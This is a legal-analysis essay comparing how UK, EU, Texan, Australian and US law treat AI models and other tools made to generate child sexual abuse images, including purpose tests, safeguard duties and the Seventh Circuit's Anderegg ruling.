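English law has long banned some objects because of what people make them for. The Prevention of Crime Act 1953 forbids carrying an offensive weapon in public without a good reason, and its definition includes any article "made or adapted for use for causing injury". If police find somebody carrying a flick knife in public, the prosecution does not have to show that anyone has ever used it to injure someone. The Fraud Act 2006 similarly bans possessing articles for use in fraud, and counts programs and data as articles.

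Some people think the law should treat weights the same way. On this view, it does not matter whether a file contains abuse images or only learned patterns, as long as somebody made it to produce such images. Parliament took this approach in section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in wording very close to the 1953 Act's.

### Why ministers created a new offence

The Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes how offenders take off-the-shelf models, train them further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the resulting models to other offenders at a considerable profit. According to the factsheet, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. The IWF found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025.

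Prosecutors could have tried to use the existing offence of possessing indecent photographs, but they would have had to prove that a specialised model had memorised a particular illegal picture. Many such models may not have memorised one, and an adapter trained on ordinary photographs of a child has no illegal picture to memorise. Redefining a photograph to include any data that can generate one would have removed the need for that proof, but it would also have made every capable general model illegal to possess.

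A ban on tools avoids both problems. Prosecutors do not need to find a picture in the file, and people who own a general model are not guilty merely because of what it could produce. Their legal position is also less likely to change with new discoveries about the model. If a popular general model were found to reproduce a known abuse photograph, its owners might be at risk under the older possession offence. But the model would not become a "CSA image-generator", the new offence's term for the banned tools, because nobody made it for producing abuse images.

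The gap ministers wanted to fill was narrower than the factsheet suggests. Anyone who trains a model on abuse images must first have the images, which is already a crime. Someone who sells a model believing that the buyer will make illegal images with it could already face a charge of assisting an offence under the Serious Crime Act 2007. The new offence matters most for people who have a specialised model but no illegal images, perhaps because they have deleted them or have not generated any yet. It also matters for people who train a model on lawful photographs of a real child to produce abuse images of that child.

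### What the offence covers

Section 72 adds a new section 46A to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. The new section makes it an offence to make or adapt a thing for use in creating CSA images or facilitating their creation, or to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Sections 73 and 74 create nearly identical offences in Northern Ireland and Scotland.

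The word "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. Weights are plainly information in electronic form, so it does not matter whether they are an article, a copy or a photograph. The offence is not limited to AI. A text file of prompts could also be a CSA image-generator if somebody wrote it for that purpose, and so could a computer, because the list is not exhaustive.

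Because the definition includes services, it covers someone who runs a website that generates abuse images on request, even if the customers never receive the weights. The customers probably do not possess the generator. The Act does not define possession, but in October 2026 the Ministry of Justice issued guidance on some of the pornography offences in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The guidance applies the usual test of custody or control to things kept in a cloud account. On that reading, someone who keeps an adapter in online storage possesses it, but someone who logs in to another person's generator controls only their own account.

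In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, CSA images include indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs of children, and "prohibited images" such as drawings and cartoons. The Scottish offence in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* leaves out prohibited images. If all three sections were in force, a model specialised in drawn abuse images would be illegal in England but not in Scotland.

Because the tool offence includes prohibited images, the law in England and Wales will punish the means of producing them more heavily than the result. Making or keeping a tool for producing such images will carry up to five years in prison, while possessing one carries up to three and making one is not in itself an offence. This is unusual, though one can defend it on the ground that a tool can produce any number of pictures. For photographs and pseudo-photographs, the result carries the heavier maximum sentence,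 as is more conventional, since making one carries up to ten years.

The word "facilitating" matters mostly for adapters. Without it, a defendant might argue that the base model creates the images and the adapter only helps. Taken alone, the word would also cover a graphics card or a power supply. These fall outside the offence because nobody made them for creating abuse images, so the offence's scope depends almost entirely on what counts as making a thing for that use.

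### The purpose test

Whether a file is a CSA image-generator depends on the purpose it was made for, not on what it can produce. A general model might produce extremely realistic abuse images and fall outside the definition, while an adapter that an incompetent offender trained to make such images might fall within it even if it produces nothing recognisable. Training data are evidence of purpose, sometimes very strong evidence, but they are not conclusive. A developer who unknowingly trains a general model on a dataset that includes illegal images has not made the model for use in creating more of them.

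Under the 1953 Act, an offensive weapon can also be anything that the person carrying it *intends* to use to cause injury, so a kitchen knife becomes one when someone carries it to stab a neighbour. Section 46A has no such category. It covers only things made or adapted to produce abuse images, like the flick knife made to cause injury and the bottle deliberately broken for that purpose. A man who keeps an ordinary image model and intends to produce abuse images with it therefore seems to have no CSA image-generator, even if his intention is clear.

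A prosecutor could try to get around this by arguing that downloading weights makes a new thing, since English courts treat downloading an indecent photograph as making one. On this argument, a man who downloads weights to produce abuse images has made that thing for the forbidden use. This would bring the missing category back in, and would also make the separate offence of possession largely unnecessary for anyone who had downloaded a file for that purpose. The judges in the photograph cases were concerned with the spread of the images themselves, and they probably would not treat copies of lawful software the same way.

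Adapting a thing probably means changing it. In *R v Formosa* (1991), a firearms case, the Court of Appeal held that a man had not adapted a washing-up liquid bottle by filling it with acid, because the bottle itself was unchanged. By the same reasoning, fine-tuning a model adapts it because the weights change, but typing an illegal request into an ordinary program does not adapt the program.

The government describes the offence more narrowly than the legislation does. According to its factsheet, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* criminalises models that offenders have "optimised" to create CSAM, and "will not criminalise AI developers". But the offence as enacted neither requires optimisation nor exempts developers. If it required optimisation, a court might expect evidence that the model had improved, such as a comparison with the original. Instead, the prosecution need only prove the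 purpose, and the thing need not be an AI model at all. The makers of general models are safe only because they did not make them for creating abuse images, and a company that made a model for that purpose would commit the offence.

The factsheet shows what the Home Office meant to exclude, but courts would give it little weight. Under *Pepper v Hart* (1992), judges may consult what ministers told Parliament if a statute is ambiguous. The Home Office published the factsheet on 11 May 2026, twelve days after the Act received Royal Assent, so Parliament did not have that document when it passed the law. Prosecutors may well follow the government's description when deciding whom to charge. That would protect most developers in practice, but a charging policy is easier to change than a statute.

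### The defences, and who must prove them

The prosecution must first prove that a person charged with possession had the thing and, on the ordinary meaning of possession, that he knew he had it. If it also proves that somebody made or adapted the thing for the forbidden use, the accused has several defences, each of which he must prove on the balance of probabilities.

One defence, available only for possession, applies if someone sent the defendant the generator without his asking for it and he did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Another covers possession, supply and offers to supply, and applies if he neither knew nor had cause to suspect that the thing was a CSA image-generator. This second defence could matter a good deal, because opening a weights file does not reveal its purpose and a seller can give it any name. But someone who downloads an adapter from a forum where people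 discuss abuse images will find it hard to prove that he had no cause to suspect it.

A defendant might also argue that having to prove his ignorance is incompatible with the presumption of innocence. In *R v Lambert* (2001), most of the Law Lords were prepared to read a similar defence in drugs law as requiring the defendant only to raise the issue with some evidence, which the prosecution would then have to disprove. Courts have since upheld some burdens of proof on defendants and reduced others, so it is hard to predict how they would treat this one.

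The defence of ignorance does not cover making or adapting a CSA image-generator. This is sensible if "for use" refers to the maker's own purpose, since makers know their own purposes. It would be alarming if someone else's purpose were enough. Suppose a client sends a freelance programmer ordinary photographs of a girl, says she is his daughter and asks for an adapter to make birthday cards, but actually wants to produce abuse images. If the client's purpose counted, the programmer would have made a CSA image-generator and would have no defence to a charge of making it, though he would have one to a charge of supplying it.

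A court would probably avoid that result. Judges presume that a serious offence requires a guilty mind unless Parliament has clearly provided otherwise, as the House of Lords held in *B (A Minor) v DPP* (2000). The court could acquit the programmer and still convict the client, under the ordinary rule that someone who commits a crime through an innocent person is guilty of it.

Further defences cover acts done to prevent, detect or investigate crime or for criminal proceedings, as well as acts by the intelligence agencies and by Ofcom, the online safety regulator. Internet companies that unknowingly store a user's files are also exempt. But section 46A has no general defence of "legitimate reason", like the one in section 160 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988 for people who possess indecent photographs. A journalist who buys a specialised model to expose its seller would have to argue that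 he did so to detect crime. An academic who collects such models to study how they work would have a weaker argument, unless the government had authorised the work under the separate technology testing defence.

If a company commits the offence with the consent or connivance of a director or manager, that person is also guilty. British nationals and companies can be liable for acts abroad. An offender sentenced to at least 12 months, or at least six months in Northern Ireland, is placed on the sex offenders' register.

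### Tools for making fake intimate images of adults

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* deals with similar tools for making sexual images of adults. Another government summary of the Act calls them "nudification tools", because the best-known kind turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Helen Holder, a partner at the law firm Kangs, explains that a "purported intimate image" is a fake that looks like a real photograph or film of an adult in an intimate state. Creating such an image without consent became a crime only on 6 February 2026, when the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought the offence into force.

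| | Child abuse images (section 72) | Fake intimate images of adults (section 99) |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden acts | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply | Making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply |
| Test of purpose | What somebody made or adapted the thing for | What a reasonable person would think the defendant made, adapted or supplied it for |
| Defence of ignorance | For possession and supply | None |
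| Defence of taking precautions | None | All reasonable steps to prevent use without consent |
| Maximum sentence | Five years | Three years |
| In force | Not in late August 2026 | Since 29 June 2026 |

Parliament had a good reason not to ban possession of tools that make fake nudes of adults. An adult can consent to such an image, as an actor might for a film, so the tools have some lawful uses. The defence in section 99 reflects this by requiring precautions against use without the person's consent. Consent cannot make an indecent image of a child lawful in the same way, and a person has little reason to keep a model made for producing such images except to use it or pass it on.

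In other respects section 99 is the broader offence. It applies the test of purpose to supplying as well as making, so someone could break the law by supplying an ordinary photo editor that he advertised as a way to undress colleagues in photos. A reasonable person would say that he was supplying it for that use, whatever its designers intended. Under section 72, a seller who advertised an ordinary image model to people who wanted abuse images would not seem to commit the supply offence, because nobody had made or adapted the model to produce such images. Prosecutors would have to rely on the general law about assisting crime, or argue that the seller had made or adapted something else.

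The reasonable-person test also makes it harder for a developer to rely on his private intentions. If his app's main visible function is to undress people in photographs, he cannot avoid liability by insisting that he built it for fashion design. He would have to prove that he took *all* reasonable steps to prevent abuse, which is a demanding standard. Section 72 has no reasonable-person test, although the same Act inserted both offences into the same statute. A court could reasonably infer that section 72 depends on what the maker actually intended. A jury can still infer his intention from how he trained the model and what he told customers, so the difference would matter mainly where the evidence of his state of mind was weak.

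### When the offences take effect

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, as the law firm DWF notes. Only some of its provisions, including section 99, took effect on 29 June. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) followed on 15 October and gives police forces non-statutory guidance on the new offence.

Section 255 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets different authorities decide when the child abuse offences take effect. The Secretary of State decides for section 72 in England and Wales, the Department of Justice in Northern Ireland for section 73, and the Scottish Ministers for section 74. None of the three sections was in force on 25 August 2026.

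Ministers have brought other provisions into force since then. Powell, in *MOJ circular*, reports that a Ministry of Justice notice in November covered sections 104, 105, 107 and 137, which concern child abduction and certain kinds of pornography. The government's online text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also listed a later instrument bringing section 242 into force. Neither announcement covers section 72, but neither is a complete list of commencements, so the status of section 72 after August is uncertain.

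Section 72 is not yet in force, which leaves an odd gap in the law. An app that undresses anyone in a photograph can fall under section 99 because it works on adults, but a model made solely to produce sexual images of children falls outside that section because its images do not appear to show adults. The images that model produces remain illegal.

People will not be safe from section 72 merely because they got a model before it takes effect. In its guidance on the pornography offences in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the Ministry of Justice described possession as a continuing act and told people to delete forbidden images before those offences began on 6 November. The same reasoning would apply to a specialised model that somebody downloaded in 2025 and still has on the first day of the new offence. Someone who made such a model in 2025 and deleted it before that day would not be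 guilty.

### Five files on a disk

Suppose section 72 is in force and police in England find five files on a man's disk. They have evidence that he is sexually interested in children, but have found no illegal images.

The first file is an unmodified general image model. It can produce abuse images, but its developer made it to produce pictures of all kinds, so it is not a CSA image-generator. The man's sexual interests do not change that, because the offence does not cover ordinary things that their owner intends to misuse. The prosecution's only realistic argument would be that he made a new copy for the forbidden use when he downloaded the model. It would have to prove what he intended at the time of the download, and a sexual interest in children does not prove that.

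The second file is the same model in a package with the safety filter removed. Removing the filter certainly adapts the package, but it may leave the weights unchanged, because some filters are separate programs that check pictures after the model has produced them. People remove filters for many reasons, such as to draw nudes, to make adult pornography, or to stop the filter from blocking innocent pictures by mistake. If the man removed it himself in order to produce abuse images, he has adapted the package for that use, or at least to facilitate it, and has committed the offence. If he downloaded a version a stranger had prepared for adult pornography, he probably possesses no CSA image-generator, even if the two packages are identical.

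That is awkward for a ban on possession, because police can usually identify a banned item, such as a flick knife or heroin, by examining it. With model weights, they would have to find out who altered the file and why, and the alteration may have happened years ago in another country.

The third file, an adapter trained on abuse images, is the clearest case. It would be hard to think of an innocent explanation for an adapter that makes a general model better at producing such images, and the word "facilitating" covers a file that works only with another model. If the man trained the adapter himself, he must also have had the images, so he could face heavier charges for those. If he downloaded it, the prosecution would have to prove what its maker intended, but how the adapter works would normally be enough proof. He could then try to prove that he had no cause to suspect what it was.

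Even here, the training data do not settle whether the offence applies. An engineer at a child protection charity might train an adapter on the same images to help a model recognise them and refuse to produce them. She would need legal authority to handle the images, but she would not have made the adapter for use in creating more. A ban on any model trained on abuse images would have covered her adapter but not the fourth file.

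The fourth file is an adapter trained on ordinary photographs of one child. Ministers clearly wanted the offence to cover some files of this kind, since the factsheet mentions models trained on "the likeness of a specific child". But a grandfather who wants to put his granddaughter in an illustrated story might train an identical adapter from the same photographs. His adapter would be lawful, even though the offender's would be a CSA image-generator. Because the files are the same, the case would depend on other evidence, such as the offender's messages to other offenders, notes about what he planned to make, or a folder where he kept the adapter with the third file.

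The case is harder if the grandfather makes the adapter and the offender copies it from a shared family folder. No one made it for creating abuse images, so on the natural reading the offender does not commit the offence by possessing it, although he may have the same plans as a man who trained his own and be as much of a danger to the child. Parliament could have covered this case by adding the 1953 Act's further category of things that their owner intends for the forbidden use. This would require proof of the owner's intention, so it would not criminalise the grandfather or the millions of people who own a general model.

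The fifth file is ordinary 3D software. Suppose there is proof that the man used it to build scenes of child abuse. The company that wrote it meant it for games and films, and he has not adapted it by using it, any more than the man in *Formosa* adapted his bottle. The program is therefore outside the offence. A scene file he built with it may fall within the offence, because it is information in electronic form that he made so that the software could turn it into an abuse image. If he altered the program by writing an extension for that purpose, the extension would also fall within the offence.

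A prosecutor might do better to consider the files together. The definition does not require a "thing" to be a single file, so if the man had connected the general model, the unfiltered package and the two adapters into one working system, that system could be something he had made for creating abuse images. This would fairly describe what he had done, and it would cover the borrowed adapter too. But the prosecutor would need evidence that he had assembled the parts for that purpose. If the five files were merely stored on the same disk, it would be difficult to say that he had made anything out of them.

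## Bans on generators in the European Union and other countries

The UK offence depends on why somebody made a tool, which prosecutors may struggle to prove. Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has had a ban that can apply without evidence of purpose. A company can break it by releasing an image generator that foreseeably produces abuse images and lacks adequate safeguards.

The EU's ban is part of the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, which has prohibited a short list of practices since February 2025. The original list did not include sexual images. Euronews (2026) reported that Michael McNamara, one of the members of the European Parliament who led work on the amendment, said "there was perceived to be a lacuna in the law". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) filled this gap by adding two points to Article 5. Point (ba) deals with realistic sexual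 images of identifiable people who have not consented, and point (bb) deals with child sexual abuse material.

### The two limbs of Article 5(1)(bb)

Point (bb) forbids anyone to place on the market, put into service or use an AI system that generates or manipulates abuse material. It uses the definition of that material in the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse, which covers pictures of children, pictures of people who appear to be children, realistic images of children and live performances. The definition is visual, so the ban does not cover a chatbot that only writes about abuse.

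Read alone, point (bb) would cover every capable image generator, so a new paragraph 1a limits the ban on supplying systems to two cases. In the first, the system's intended purpose is to generate abuse material. The AI Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, for example in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This is close to the British test, but depends more on what the provider has published and less on what the provider privately intended.

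The second limb has several conditions, all of which must hold:

- Abuse material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions.
- A user can obtain it without "significant technical modification" of the system.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that outcome reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

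The regulation does not define "reproducible" or set a numerical threshold for it. A system that produced one illegal picture in many thousands of innocent requests would probably not qualify, but one that usually complied with direct requests for such pictures would.

"Significant technical modification" is harder to apply. Fine-tuning a model on new pictures surely counts, and turning off a filter in the settings surely does not. Loading someone else's adapter is a difficult case because it takes only a few seconds but can completely change what the model draws. Regulators have good reason to treat it as significant and pursue whoever supplied the adapter, since otherwise the provider of almost any open-weight model would have to answer for any adapter strangers made for it.

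Recital 12, part of the explanatory preamble, gives examples of safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, restricting use and detecting abuse. Under the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of abuse material. This standard is looser than the article's, which requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" it. Courts can use recitals to interpret an article but not to override it, so a provider whose filter stops 95 per cent of attempts cannot be sure that it has complied. The safeguards must also withstand foreseeable attempts to get round them, unless those attempts need significant technical modification, so a filter that fails whenever the user rewords the request would not be enough.

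### Capability without purpose

The second limb applies to a system based on what it would produce if someone asked. An authority doesn't have to find an illegal image in the weights or in anyone's possession, or show that the provider wanted one.

The ban does not make the capability itself unlawful. Recital 12 states that providers may still develop systems technically able to generate images of any kind. Suppose two companies have identical weights. One runs them behind a website with effective filters, and the other releases them in an app without filters. The second company may be breaking the law while the first is not.

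Product safety law usually works this way. A manufacturer whose heaters cause fires cannot defend itself by proving that it intended them to warm rooms. People who object to criminalising models for what they can generate have less reason to object to such a rule, because the provider can comply without giving up the model, and an illustrator who downloads it does not become an offender.

The vagueness of the second limb is a more serious objection. Developers cannot be sure what "reasonable", "adequate" and "foreseeable" require, and the state of the art will change. Vague standards are common in business regulation, where companies can take advice, consult guidance and negotiate with the regulator. They would be much harder to defend in an offence that could send a private person to prison for having a file. Proving that a system reproducibly generates abuse images may also require somebody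 to generate them, so the regulation leaves room for authorised testing under national law.

### Who has to comply

The ban on supply applies to providers, meaning those who develop a system, or have one developed, and place it on the market or put it into service under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text of the Act, shows that the Act also covers providers in other countries who place systems on the EU market.

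Article 5 does not forbid possessing a generator. It forbids use only where the "deployer", the Act's word for a user, acts for the purpose of generating or manipulating the prohibited material. A person does not break Article 5 by keeping an unfiltered generator on a laptop, or by using it to design posters. Recital 12 expressly protects lawful use of a system whose provider should have added safeguards, as well as the accidental generation of illegal material.

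Even that rule may not cover the most obvious offender, a man who makes abuse images at home for himself, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional activity. A regulator could argue that a serious crime is never merely a personal activity. The man might also count as a provider if he built the system himself, since supplying a system "for own use" is one way of putting it into service. The exclusion matters little in practice, because national criminal law already punishes people for producing most such images, and recital 15 preserves those prosecutions.

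The AI Act defines placing a system on the market as making it available in the EU for the first time, but companies released several widely used open-weight generators years before the ban. Regulators are unlikely to ignore a company that still offers one of these systems, but a company that withdrew its model in 2024 has nothing left to place on the market, even though copies still circulate.

### Penalties and enforcement

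The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined €140 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises, however, the AI Act sets the maximum at the *lower* of the two figures. A business with three employees and a turnover of €1 million could be fined no more than €70,000 for selling an app made specifically to produce abuse images. Its owners would probably worry more about prosecution under national criminal law.

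According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, national authorities share enforcement with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises advanced AI. Only the AI Office handles systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model or that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. A start-up that builds an app on someone else's open-weight model would ordinarily answer to a national authority. The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to a system and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate.

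On the day the ban took effect, the Commission also used the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were keeping "nudification" apps off their services. It used that law because Article 5 is aimed at those who provide or use a system and does not make an app store liable for listing one. The Commission also published draft guidelines on the new bans and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

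Some critics think the law needs to go further on open-weight models. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, 46 of whom were women, to sexual deepfakes. Of these 50, 22 were linked through a page that showed their portrait or biography next to an AI tool for undressing people. The brief recommends that the EU's rules also cover such gateway pages and the misuse of open-weight models. Its evidence concerns adults, but a ban that targets providers has the same weakness for images of children, because there may be no company left to fine once the weights are on thousands of private computers.

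### The revised directive on child sexual abuse

The EU is also preparing a criminal offence. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on criminal law rules* (2026) announced that negotiators for the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had agreed on 22 June 2026 to revise the 2011 directive. The new offences include ones concerning instruction manuals for offenders and AI systems "specifically designed or adapted" to produce abuse material, according to the summary in CDE Almería's *La Comisión celebra el acuerdo político sobre las normas de derecho penal*.

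That is a purpose test, or close to one, and the word "specifically" seems to exclude general models. It leaves some room for argument about a model designed for several uses, including abuse. IWF (2026) lists the criminal acts as designing, adapting, distributing and supplying such systems. If that list is complete, the directive will not require countries to punish possession, which the United Kingdom has decided to punish. Someone who downloads and keeps a specialised model would then be guilty only in member states whose parliaments went further than the directive required.

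The agreement was still awaiting formal adoption on 2 December 2026, according to *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), an explainer from INHOPE, an international network of reporting hotlines. Once it is adopted, national governments will have three years to change their criminal codes, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU deal on combating child sexual abuse*. Even if adoption comes early in 2027, some countries might have no such offence until 2030. The AI Act's ban needs no national legislation of this kind, so for several years many member states may be able to fine a company for an unsafe general model but have no specific offence for an individual who makes a specialised one.

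### Texas and Australia

Texas has the narrowest test. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025 and in force since 1 January 2026, forbids developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing or distributing child pornography, or of helping others to do so. It does not forbid possession. The state's attorney general gives the developer 60 days to fix a violation before seeking civil penalties, which can reach $200,000 for a violation that cannot be fixed.

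The "sole intent" requirement fully protects general developers, but it may also protect some developers the legislators did not mean to protect. Someone who builds one generator for both adult pornography and abuse images, and advertises it for both, does not have the sole intent of producing abuse images. He might still face charges under ordinary criminal law for helping his customers. The same act sets a lower bar for chatbots that hold sexual conversations while imitating a child, requiring only that the developer acted intentionally. Texas therefore regulates these chatbots more strictly than image generators, while the EU's ban does not cover this kind of text.

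In Australia, an enforceable industry standard under the Online Safety Act 2021 applies to generative AI services and to services that distribute models, with civil penalties for noncompliance, as Childlight reported in April 2025. The standard puts duties on the websites where people share weights, which may be easier for a regulator to find than the anonymous users who upload them. It does nothing about copies that people have already downloaded.

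Australian criminal law still targets the images. Courts in Victoria and Tasmania have sentenced people for producing abuse material with AI, but Childlight found no case in Australia or New Zealand of a software creator or training dataset owner being held criminally liable. It also found no pending reform in either country that would make them criminally liable.

### One model under each test

Suppose a company in Canada trains a general image model for illustrators and advertisers. It releases the model free on its website, with the software needed to run it, and people around the world download it. The company has added no filter and has not trained the model to refuse anything. It knows from news reports about earlier models that some people will ask for abuse images, and authorised testers find that the model usually produces them on request.

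| Law | Test | Is the release covered? |
|---|---|---|
| UK, section 72 (not in force in late August 2026) | Somebody made or adapted the thing for creating abuse images | No |
| EU AI Act, first limb | Abuse material is the intended purpose | No |
| EU AI Act, second limb | Abuse material is foreseeable and reproducible, and safeguards are inadequate | Probably |
| Revised EU directive (not yet adopted) | Somebody specifically designed or adapted the system for abuse material | Probably not |
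| Texas | Producing abuse material is the developer's sole intent | No |
| Australia | The service falls within the industry standard | Probably, as a service that distributes models |

The company's knowledge of misuse does not change the answer under British or Texan law. A carmaker knows that some customers will speed, but it does not make cars for that purpose. Under the second part of the EU's test, the same knowledge is nearly decisive against the company because it shows that the misuse was foreseeable.

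The EU answer is only "probably" because Article 5 applies to AI *systems*, and the AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system when somebody adds other parts, such as a user interface. A package that includes the software to run the model looks like a system. If the company had released only the weights, it could argue that it had supplied a model and that whoever built an app from it was the provider. The Act's exemption for open-source systems would not help the company, because it excludes systems that fall under Article 5. Recital 12 also mentions open-source releases when discussing which corrective measures are reasonable, so legislators evidently expected the ban to cover some of those releases.

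If the company cleaned its training data and trained the model to refuse requests for abuse images, so that users could obtain them only by fine-tuning it, the release would probably become lawful in the EU. It was already lawful in Britain and Texas. A purpose test gives a well-meaning developer no legal reason to make its model safer, which is the best argument for the EU's approach.

Section 72, once it is in force, will cover an offender who trains an adapter to produce abuse images of a neighbour's child and shares it with nobody. The Texan ban on developing a system solely for that purpose could also apply to him, if an adapter counts as a system. The AI Act is of little use against him, because he has placed nothing on the market and has no turnover on which to base a fine. To deal with both him and the Canadian company, a country needs a rule requiring safeguards from those who release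 models and an offence covering those who adapt models for the purpose of producing abuse images. The EU will have roughly that combination once its member states have put the revised directive into national law.

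## The view that the law should punish images and conduct, not capability

Both the British offence and the EU ban can apply before anyone has generated an illegal picture. Some people think that is too early. They would punish people who make, keep or share abuse images or who harm children, but would not restrict the software, because they think someone who merely owns a capable model has harmed no one. In most countries this is a policy argument, which a legislature is free to reject. In the United States it is also a constitutional one, because the courts have protected some of the images themselves.

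### Four Supreme Court decisions

The First Amendment protects most pictures, but not obscene ones. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if it appeals to prurient interest by community standards, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, Judge Lee (2026) traced how the Supreme Court applied that rule and departed from it in four cases.

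*Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) concerned a man convicted after police found three reels of obscene film in his home. Georgia argued that it was protecting his mind from the effects of obscenity. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction, saying that the government has "no business telling a man, sitting alone in his own house", which books to read or films to watch. Under later decisions, a person may keep an obscene film at home but has no right to buy it, import it or carry it across state lines.

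*New York v. Ferber* (1982) concerned a man who had sold two sexual films of young boys to an undercover police officer. New York's highest court had struck down the law used to convict him because it also covered material that was not obscene. The Supreme Court held that sexual images of real children have no First Amendment protection, whether or not they are obscene. It reasoned that making such material harms the children filmed and that sales give producers a financial motive to make it.

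Eight years later, in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), a man convicted over four photographs in his home relied on *Stanley*. The Court distinguished the two cases because Georgia had tried to control what Stanley thought, whereas Ohio wanted to protect the children in the pictures by destroying the market for such images.

In 1996, Congress extended the federal ban on child pornography to any image that "appears to be" of a minor, even if no child was involved in making it. The wording was broad enough to cover a Renaissance painting, as Reason's *A Constitutionally Dubious California Bill Would Ban Possession of AI-Generated Child Pornography* recalls. A trade association for the adult entertainment industry challenged the law, and the Supreme Court struck down that provision in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The Court reasoned that the law did not require obscenity and that *Ferber*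 had based its reasoning on how producers made the pictures, not on what they showed.

The Court also rejected the government's four other justifications. The government argued that offenders could use virtual images to seduce children, but the Court replied that the state cannot ban what adults may see just because a child might see it too. To the argument that the images encourage abuse, the Court answered that the connection was remote. The government also claimed that a ban would shrink the market for real abuse images. The Court found this implausible because few producers would risk prison by abusing children if computer images sold equally well. When the government said that prosecutors would struggle to prove which images were real, the Court answered that the state may not "suppress lawful speech as the means to suppress unlawful speech".

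The Court did not rule on "morphed" images, made by altering innocent pictures of real children, but said they were closer to the films in *Ferber*. It also suggested that a much stronger link between virtual images and actual abuse might justify a ban. Congress responded in 2003 with section 1466A, which covers images of imaginary children only if they are obscene.

### *United States v. Anderegg*

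In October 2023 Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent a minor abuse images that appeared to be AI-generated. Police traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin. The government alleges that he installed Stable Diffusion on his laptop, added components to it and generated realistic sexual images of young children. The Independent reported that investigators found more than 13,000 AI-generated images on his devices, many of them abuse material. When the Justice Department announced his arrest, the deputy attorney general said that "CSAM generated by AI is still CSAM".

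Prosecutors charged Anderegg under section 1466A with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and separately with transferring obscene material to a child under sixteen. He claimed a right to both produce and possess such images in his own home, according to Quimbee's *United States v. Anderegg*. In February 2025 the district judge, James Peterson, agreed about possession and dismissed that count, but left the other three for trial. The government appealed.

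The Seventh Circuit unanimously upheld the dismissal on 25 August 2026. According to the text at LAW.co, the government first tried to distinguish *Stanley* by pointing out that Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and that he had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet. The judges replied that Stanley's reels had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government also argued that *Stanley* concerned only obscenity involving adults, but the judges held that the decision had depended on the privacy of the home, not on what the films showed.

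That left the question whether the images were more like those in *Osborne*. The government gave the same four reasons for treating them that way that the Supreme Court had rejected in 2002, and it had no new evidence of a link to abuse. The judges looked at some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive. A 2021 US Sentencing Commission study found that 43.9 per cent of federal possession offenders had engaged in aggravating conduct before or alongside the offence. That figure covers only people already convicted and does not show that the pictures caused the conduct. An earlier Commission report said that most research suggested viewing alone did not cause sexual offending.

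The ruling protects only private possession at home of images "not depicting a particular child", in the words of *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*, an account of the case by the advocacy group PACT. That is much less than the headlines might suggest. Together with the earlier decisions, the ruling leaves American law roughly as follows.

| What the image shows | Keeping it at home | Making it | Sharing it |
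|---|---|---|---|
| The abuse of a real child | Punishable | Punishable | Punishable |
| An identifiable child in a fabricated sexual scene | Punishable, according to several appeals courts | Punishable | Punishable |
| No real child, obscene | Protected in the Seventh Circuit | Punishable, so far | Punishable |
| No real child, not obscene | Protected | Protected | Protected |

The last row matters less than it seems, because a court would probably find most realistic pictures of child abuse obscene. The entry is marked "so far" because Anderegg can still contest the production charge on appeal if a jury convicts him.

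The ruling binds federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, but not state courts, which can enforce their own laws. Ramirez (2026), in *Illinois man charged under Wisconsin AI child porn law*, reported that Wisconsin prosecutors had charged a man with three counts of possession under a new state law on virtual images. His lawyers had already objected on constitutional grounds, and they can now cite *Anderegg*.

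The judges were uneasy about the result. Judge Lee wrote a separate opinion, joined by Judge Kolar, asking the Supreme Court for guidance. He cited Justice Thomas's 2002 prediction that technology might one day make it impossible to prove that any picture was real. Justice Thomas had said the government might then have a compelling reason to ban some lawful images. Judge Lee wrote that, according to some experts, technology may have already reached that point.

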